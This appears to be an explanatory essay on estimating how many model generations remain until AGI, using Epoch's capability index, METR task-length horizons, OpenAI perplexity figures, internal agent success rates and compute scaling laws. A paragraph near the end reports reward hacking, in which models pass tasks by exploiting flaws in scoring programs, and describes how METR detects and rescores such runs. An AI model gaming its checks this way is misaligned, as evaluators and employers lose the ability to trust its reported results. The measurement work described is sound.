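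Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.2. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model 10 points higher should score 88%, and one 20 points higher 98%. Both steps are equal gains in ability, but the first adds 38 percentage points to the score and the second only 10, so a forecaster should not measure progress directly by scores on a benchmark where models are already close to 100%.

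Only the difference between C and D matters in the formula, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI set both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 19% more capable than GPT-4. Gains can be compared, because Epoch AI designed the scale so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete.

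Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in the index. Every new result can slightly change the scores of old models. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, which inflates their models' scores, and some of the results come from the developers' own reports. Epoch AI reduces the bias from those reports by running its own tests and adding results from independently run leaderboards. To keep the scores stable, it scores only models with at least four benchmark results.

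### What each GPT generation has added

Epoch AI's scores are 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra.

| Step | Months | Gain in ECI points | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 17 | 16 |

GPT-6 added 30% less than GPT-5 did, but it arrived in less than half the time, so the gain per year rose by more than half. Progress therefore slowed if measured per named model but accelerated if measured per year.

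These figures allow a small test of the method. In August 2025, a forecaster who expected GPT-6 to add as much as GPT-5 had would have predicted a score of 174, which was 7 points too high. One who expected the old yearly pace to continue would have predicted 161 for September 2026, which was 6 points too low, so neither would have done well.

Later models make the choice of name look even more arbitrary. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* records that the best score on the index has since risen to 173, and Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has matched Claude Fable 5.2. If those two models hold the record, GPT-6.2 has almost exactly the score of 174 that the forecaster expected of GPT-6. The forecast would have looked excellent if OpenAI had waited until November and called that model GPT-6. Smaller version changes had already brought large gains. GPT-5.2 scored 5 points higher than GPT-5 after four months,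 and Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points, roughly half the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

GPT-5's 24-point gain over GPT-4 did not come evenly either. About 11 points came in the 18 months to September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6, and the other 13 came in the next 11 months. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, developers began to train models to reason at length. Epoch AI found that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training. Using 24 points as the normal gain per generation therefore assumes that major new methods will keep arriving at about the same rate, one per generation.

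### OpenAI's measurements of its base models

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a different measure of progress, which covers only pretraining. He suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a fragment of text) in material kept out of its training. OpenAI tests models on its own internal code and reports the logarithm of the perplexity, where lower is better.

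GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model as someone choosing among 2.1. Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems once the company upgraded to the model at 0.76, even though the improvement in score looks small.

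The perplexity series gives a very different history from the ECI. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. The ECI rose by 29 points between those two models. OpenAI therefore went through hardly any base-model generations from March 2023 to December 2025, and nearly all the progress in that period came from post-training. Perplexity then began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI's contribution to the research.

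Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggested that GPT-5 was probably not built on a substantially better pretrained model, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected weak returns from pretraining. It lowered its probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, because 2025 had brought no very large jump. One reader objected that OpenAI might have wanted the smallest model that could match its competitors, in which case GPT-5 was little evidence of what was possible. The November series supports the guess about GPT-5's base model. But the steep fall since then better fits Transformer's explanation that a shortage of computing power had held pretraining back while there was still plenty to gain.

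Part of the flat stretch could come from the way OpenAI measures. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and Zvi notes a concern that the series may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens and a model predicts the text as well as before, its total error is divided by fewer tokens. A score of 0.91 then becomes 1.01, which could hide real progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also worries that the curve's shape is an artifact. Zvi doubts it, but concedes that the held-out sample is small.

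Comparing models between companies has the same difficulty. Suleyman reported 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use its test data. For other companies, he suggested measuring the error per byte of text, which does not depend on the tokenizer. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers raised a more basic objection, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

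Perplexity has two larger defects as a way of estimating the distance to AGI, and Pachocki states both. It doesn't measure any gains from post-training, including the reasoning that accounts for so much of the ECI's rise. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, roughly half as far again as OpenAI has come since GPT-4, but he does not know which ones. It would therefore be very hard to justify choosing a particular score as the target for AGI, even though progress toward it would be easy to measure.

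### Dividing the gap by the gain

With a scale, a target and a typical gain, the simplest estimate of the number of generations left is one division:

N = (T − P) / g

Here T is the score that would count as AGI, P is the present score and g is the gain per generation.

The economist Robin Hanson used the same reasoning long before anyone had a score for general ability. Starting in 2012, he informally asked researchers with about twenty years' experience in a branch of AI how much of the distance to human-level ability their branch had covered in that time, and whether progress had sped up. They typically answered 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. If twenty years count as a generation and the branch started near zero, a gain of 10% leaves (100 − 10) / 10 = 9 more generations, or 180 years, and a gain of 5% leaves 19, or 380 years.

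Hanson's question is sensible because experts know their field's past better than its future. But he asked only a few people, each fraction was an impression, and the division works only if the next twenty years resemble the last twenty. In 2012, neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, and the pace that Hanson's researchers remembered soon stopped being a reliable guide to progress.

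The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues replaces the impression with a measurement and has a built-in target of 100%. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, so one generation added 30 points, and

N = (100 − 57) / 30 = 1.4

By this estimate, AGI was 1.4 generations away from GPT-5. GPT-6 should score 87%, and GPT-7 should pass the AGI threshold. A published score for GPT-6 Astra would test the 87% prediction.

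The ten domains give reason to doubt the 87%. The table makes the same assumption for each domain, that GPT-6 gains as much as GPT-5 did, and caps the result at the maximum of 10.

| Domain | GPT-5 | Gain since GPT-4 | Predicted for GPT-6 | Generations from GPT-5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
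| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 7 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Working memory | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 0 | 4 | Never |
| Visual processing | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 6 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Speed | 3 | 0 | 3 | Never |
| Total | 57 | 30 | 71 | Never |

The prediction for GPT-6 falls from 87 to 71 when each domain is extrapolated separately and capped at its maximum score. A third of GPT-5's gain came from mathematics and from reading and writing, which are now at that maximum. After GPT-6 the total rises no higher than 77, because three domains showed no improvement between the two models and together are 23 points short. Assuming steady progress therefore gives 1.4 generations if the total score is extrapolated, but no finite number if each domain is.

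"Never" is too pessimistic. A domain's score can stay flat for years and then rise quickly once someone finds a method, as the score for on-the-spot reasoning did when it went from 0 to 7. But the 1.4 depends on an assumption nobody has justified, that future gains in memory and speed will make up for the gains in mathematics that can't happen again. Long-term memory storage is the domain to watch, because if Astra scores zero there for forgetting between sessions, it would need 30 of the 33 points that GPT-5 lacked elsewhere to reach 87.

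### Choosing a target on an open scale

The ECI has more models and newer data than the AGI score, but it has no maximum and no agreed value at which a model would count as AGI. Dividing the remaining points by the gain per generation gives an estimate for any chosen target. From the best score of 173, at 17 to 24 points per generation, a target of 180 is 0.3 to 0.4 generations away, 200 is 1.1 to 1.6 away, and 220 is 1.9 to 2.8 away. Nearly all the variation comes from the choice of target, which has the least evidence behind it.

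Giving people the same benchmarks would be a better way to set the target than guessing, but the result would depend heavily on who took them, since a mathematician who can solve a FrontierMath problem may do poorly on the programming tests. AGI also has to do many jobs that the index doesn't test, and failing at those jobs doesn't lower a model's ECI.

An average can hide large differences even among the abilities it covers. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-5.2 has an ECI of 155 and a model Anthropic released two and a half weeks earlier has 152, but GPT-5.2 scored 32% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and Anthropic's model scored 5%. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These help, but a forecaster would need one for every ability that the chosen definition of AGI requires.

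The general score can leave out a lot, as GPT-6.2 Astra shows. It matched the best model on the ECI, and some mathematicians and scientists were delighted with it. But most of the user reactions Zvi collected in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* were negative, and the recurring complaint was that the model solves extremely hard problems but fails to work out what the user wanted. At Every, a company whose 30-person team tried it on their own work, nobody switched back to it. They found it worse at writing than its predecessor and too quick to stop on large coding jobs. These are opinions, not controlled tests, but an employer who needs a job finished unsupervised would care more about such faults than about a tied record.

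### When the last part is slower

Dividing the gap by the gain also assumes that the last tenth of the way takes no longer than any other tenth. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* gives a small public example of progress slowing near the end. It tracks one consultant's own judgment of how close AI is to the ability of an average person, including at physical tasks. His estimate rose from 92% in March 2025 to 96% in November. At that rate, it would have reached 100% in July 2026, but it had reached only 98% by then.

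In the first half of 2026, Alan attached the same figure, 97%, to six separate advances in robotics. The tasks holding up his countdown are mostly ordinary physical work, such as assembling IKEA furniture. Google DeepMind's latest robot model, released in July, could unscrew a light bulb in 92% of attempts but install one in only 36%. A percentage close to 100 is therefore a poor guide to the time left if progress is slowest on the remaining tasks.

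Saturated benchmarks distort the estimate in the other direction, by making progress look slower than it is. Scores on a fixed benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve. Zvi attributes this to how people write the questions, since the hardest are seldom much harder than the easiest. Models therefore go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a short time, after which the score can barely rise. The ECI can correct for this only while developers keep supplying harder tests. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is now 100%, so this test can no longer distinguish the strongest model from a still stronger one.

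Revising an index can drastically change the measured gain between two models. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Willison (2026) quoted the testing company Artificial Analysis as giving it 61 points on its Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days the company had revised the index, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead, though neither model had changed. Dividing the remaining distance to AGI by a gain of zero gives no answer, and AGI would seem out of reach of any number of such steps, whereas dividing by a gain of 6 gives a finite number of generations.

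## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

A point on the ECI or on the AGI score has no meaning outside its index, so it is hard to judge how many points would make an AGI. Working time is easier to interpret, because most people know roughly what a colleague can finish in an hour, a week or a year. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs. If that length keeps doubling at a steady rate, the distance to AGI can be counted in doublings and converted into months, then into generations.

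### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from its own quality checks.

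The AI model then gets the same instructions and attempts each task six times. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the length of the task. A computer chooses h and β so that the curve matches the model's results as closely as possible. On a task of length h the model should succeed half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. The slope, β, is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate:

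horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. With a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. At 99%, the same curve gives about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. The 20-second figure is only an extrapolation, but it shows that a 12-hour horizon guarantees little to someone who needs almost every task done correctly.

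A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works on them. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's chance of success on any one of them can be far from 50%. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

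### From 50 minutes to the end of the scale

Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They tested 13 leading models from 2019 to 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Many readers took the trend as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected in May 2025 that the study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts but otherwise showed little about AGI.

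METR revised its tasks in January 2026, increasing the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives some of the revised results, along with the February figure for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
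| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The doubling time now depended on the starting year of the trend. It was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's series to October 2024, around when developers began training models to reason at length.

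By then the models were close to the limit of what METR could measure. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee who had expected slower progress. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

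METR responded with an update in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results for public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The update added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks.

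METR's January doubling times for the trends since 2023 and since 2024 average 110 days, or about 3.6 months, which means tenfold growth every year. The ECI rises 14 points a year, and the horizon doubles with every 5 points, which gives a similar doubling time of 4.3 months. The ECI is only a partial check on METR's figures, since both measures rely heavily on programming.

### From a week of work to a year

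The number of doublings to a target is

doublings = log₂(target / present)

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If the present horizon is 40 hours, a working week, then reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would require a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. That would take about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 40 months at the original rate of seven months per doubling.

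If each later generation takes 13 months, as GPT-6 Astra did after GPT-5, a year-long horizon is 1.6 generations away at the faster rate and 3 at the slower one.

Requiring a higher success rate pushes the target further away. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the 80% horizons that benchmarks imply with records from inside AI companies. His figures put the 80% benchmark horizon at about nine hours in October 2026. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, so the same doubling times apply to both.

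| Target | Success rate | Starting horizon | Doublings | Generations at 3.6 months per doubling | Generations at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 50% | 40 hours | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 50% | 40 hours | 5.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| One year | 80% | 9 hours | 7.8 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 50% | 40 hours | 11.0 | 3.0 | 5.9 |

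These numbers are close together. A career is 480 times as long as a month, but at the faster rate, moving from a month-long horizon to a career-long one adds only 2.4 generations. This helps a forecaster who is unsure which horizon would amount to AGI.

There is a good argument for a target well below a year, since few people spend a year on a single task that can't be divided. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. If most jobs consist of tasks that take a week or less, a model that does those reliably could do most jobs.

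The argument for a longer target is that dividing up the work is part of the job. Someone has to notice in March that a decision from January was wrong, and remember why the team made it. METR's example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Long-term memory is a known weakness of GPT-5, which scored zero for long-term memory storage on the AGI score.

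The people METR times also have little or no background knowledge of the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A horizon of one year would therefore mean that a model could do what a newcomer does in a year, which an experienced employee might do much faster.

### How much the errors matter

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five hours to 66, but that range spans only one GPT generation of progress. A factor of 13 is 3.7 doublings, which take about 13 months at the faster rate. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's own staff urged people not to take the Opus 4.6 figure too literally. He adds that the data were too noisy to tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

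Other errors look smaller when converted into months of progress. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 using only its private tasks, in case the model had seen the public ones in training. The horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, a difference of less than three months of progress. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and most of the difference came from a handful of optimization problems that the model is particularly good at.

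The curve is another source of error. Models sometimes fail tasks that a person finishes in a few minutes, and the curve flattens to account for these failures. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. It is odd for a measure of ability to fall when the results are strictly better, and this is a good reason to publish both horizons.

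The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and estimated the rest. It found that 80% of individual human times were within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded, since overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

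Errors like these matter less for the doubling time. If every task is really twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But including people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the easy ones, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

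In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question the more basic assumption that every doubling of task length is equally hard. They estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks is for AI from the pattern of passes and fails, then compared these estimates with the human times. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

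GPT-4 started at about 3.5 minutes, so part of the rapid growth after 2023 occurred at task lengths where doublings were easier, and a trend that includes it may be slightly too fast for longer tasks. Nobody knows whether the relationship bends again above 30 hours, where the old suite had no tasks. Each doubling might be no harder for year-long projects than for week-long ones, or year-long projects might require abilities that shorter tasks don't.

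### Whether the growth speeds up or slows down

The growth rate matters more than any error in the present horizon, because a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 7 nearly halves the number of generations. Kwa and colleagues found that exponential growth fitted the results for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date. But the doubling time has since fallen, and a forecaster has to decide whether it will fall further.

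Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and colleagues made the best-known forecast that assumed the trend might speed up. It supported *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in 2027. One of the forecast's two methods extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They argued that an AGI could do tasks of any length that people can do, so its horizon would in effect be infinite, and a horizon that doubled at a steady rate would never become infinite.

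The 10% makes a modest difference at first. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months, the 5.6 doublings from a week to a year take 16 months instead of 20. Over a longer period it makes an enormous difference, because infinitely many doublings take a finite time:

3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … = 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months

In June 2025, a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the forecast, arguing that it gave little justification for this curve, that the curve fitted past horizons poorly, and that the choice of curve was causing the early dates. The formula supports his last objection because it doesn't include today's horizon. A model limited to one-minute tasks would reach an infinite horizon in the same 36 months as one that can manage week-long tasks. A method meant to extrapolate from data shouldn't give nearly the same answer for such different data.

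Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo acknowledged that titotal had found some real mistakes and paid him $500 for them. But they maintained their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged others to produce a better forecast. The AI Futures Project has since replaced the model.

The later data partly support both sides. The doubling time did shorten, as Lifland and his colleagues thought it might. But it seems to have shortened only once, when reasoning models arrived, which is weak evidence that every doubling will be faster than the last. According to Naam, the scenario's chart also showed AI completing months-long tasks by late 2026, while Todd's estimate is about a week.

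AI could shorten the doubling time again by doing more of the research. According to Naam, METR found that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of this acceleration by October 2026. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and leave open how much came from AI. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic insisted that METR redact the strongest evidence.

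*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts the opposite, that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers used to spend very little of their computing power on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part quickly without increasing the total. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total does. Even so, the post gives a median estimate of three years to AGI. METR's November finding that some capabilities are still growing exponentially doesn't rule out a slowdown, because growth can stay exponential with a longer doubling time.

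### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that they are so unrealistic that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks require no cooperation or competition, rarely limit resources, and seldom penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR acknowledges that its tasks are artificial, and it found that models do worse on messier ones. Witkin goes too far in calling the benchmark nearly worthless, since a model with a 12-hour horizon is clearly more useful to programmers than one with a four-minute horizon. But his criticism applies to anyone who reads a one-year horizon as the ability to do a year of somebody's job.

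METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond METR's software tasks by estimating horizons from overall success rates on existing benchmarks. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, but the horizons differed considerably in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The arrival of AGI therefore depends on the weakest ability it requires. If that ability's horizon is a thousandth of the software horizon, it is ten doublings behind, which adds three years, or 2.8 generations, to the estimate at 3.6 months per doubling.

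Even that assumes the weaker ability improves at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the speedup since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Choosing a research direction is one such task.

METR's November update tested two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people on the philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and long-standing critic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the tests and was not surprised by the results. Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, but designing evaluations is ordinary work at METR, and a model that can't do it usefully would struggle to replace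 METR's researchers.

Cheating also becomes a bigger problem as models improve. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and human reviewers, then decides how to rescore them, which can change the result a lot. Suppose a model passes half of all 40-hour tasks, but a fifth of those passes are cheats, and the slope is again 0.6. Its horizon is 40 hours if the cheats count as passes, 28 if METR leaves them out, and 20 if they count as failures. Counting cheats as failures makes sense for an employer who wants honest work, but it can underestimate a model that would have solved the task if it had found no shortcut.

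### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

The best evidence on real work comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how often the company's coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

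Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at working on the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single horizon for "AI research" therefore depends on how much of each kind of work researchers give to agents.

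Naam uses these records, and a similar chart from Google DeepMind, to argue that the famous forecasts are far too high. He estimates that the horizon at an 80% success rate is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and the original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100. He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

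Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates concern work that its own researchers know well. Naam notes that METR expected a specialist to be as much as ten times faster than its testers, and that the AI 2027 team also expected a gap. If the full factor of ten applies, OpenAI's 16 minutes correspond to 160 minutes on METR's scale, and the remaining gap is a factor of 3.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would close it in about six months. Even a hundredfold gap would take less than seven doublings, or about two years. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would quickly close such gaps, so his argument depends on his second claim, that growth on real work is much slower.

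OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check of that claim. The table shows the results of fitting the type of curve METR uses to each month's two success rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

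On real research tasks, the length of task that AI can complete with 50% success has grown not much more slowly than on METR's benchmark. The length at 80% success has almost stopped growing, as Naam found. Success rates rose much more on long tasks than they were expected to on short ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. The 80% figures are extrapolated to much shorter tasks from only two points for each month, though the October result agrees with Naam's.

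One explanation is that some failures have little to do with task length. If 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to complete, a model needs to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A better model might barely raise the score until researchers write clearer requests. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but it depends on a guess about how many tasks were faulty. Another explanation is that the models are unreliable at small things, which would be a more serious obstacle to AGI.

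At 50% success, starting from 2.2 hours and doubling every five months, agents would reach a one-year horizon in about four years, or 3.8 generations of 13 months. At 80% success, starting from 16 minutes and doubling every 19 months, they would take about 20 years, or about 19 generations. Seven months of data can't support a 20-year forecast, but they do show that "AI can do a week of work" is true only of certain tasks at a certain success rate. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents were still failing about two thirds of the tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

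## Estimating from computing power: how much is needed, how much can be built

Extrapolating task lengths or index scores assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it. Much of that progress came from training compute, which requires money and electricity and can run short. A forecaster who starts from compute has to estimate both how many generations AGI requires and how many anyone can build before money, power, chips or data run out. People often confuse these two numbers. If AGI needs three more generations and developers can build only two, the wait could be very long.

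If a generation is a hundredfold increase in compute, as it roughly was for OpenAI's early models, the first number is

N = log₁₀(required compute / present compute) / 2

A requirement 10,000 times above the present level is therefore two generations away.

### What scaling laws predict

Researchers find scaling laws by training many models and fitting a formula to the results. The best-known formula comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models and then a large one called Chinchilla:

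loss = 1.69 + 406 / M^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

M is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the loss is its average error in predicting the next token. The 1.69 is the error that would remain even with a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error added by having too small a model, and the third is the error added by having too little data. Training takes about 6 × M × D operations.

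If a developer splits compute optimally between model size and data, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, and each hundredfold increase removes about half. By this formula, a run of GPT-4's size, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ends with a loss 0.14 above the floor. One more generation, a hundredfold increase in compute, brings that to 0.07, and a second brings it to 0.03.

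The formula predicts loss, and nobody knows what loss an AGI would have. *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, gives an example of how hard it is to predict abilities. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5%, and the researchers expected that solving it would take new algorithms rather than more scale. Within about a year, models solved 50%, far more than professional forecasters had predicted. Aschenbrenner argues that abilities also improve smoothly if plotted the right way, as OpenAI did for coding problems over six orders of magnitude of compute. The formula also assumes a supply of fresh text and leaves out everything that happens after pretraining.

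### Effective compute

Raw compute understates progress because algorithms improve. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations, a developer who uses it gets the benefit of ten times as much compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all such gains since a reference date.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated these gains from METR's time horizons. They first compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same algorithms, and ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The horizons of leading models had grown faster than compute alone could explain, and the researchers attributed the rest of the growth to algorithms. They estimated a gain of 3.5 times a year, close to the half an order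 of magnitude that Aschenbrenner assumed. But the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year, and the estimate is based on only two model families.

Some algorithmic gains may not carry over from one scale to another. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this as a crux, because if the most important advances help only in large models, finding them also takes a lot of compute.

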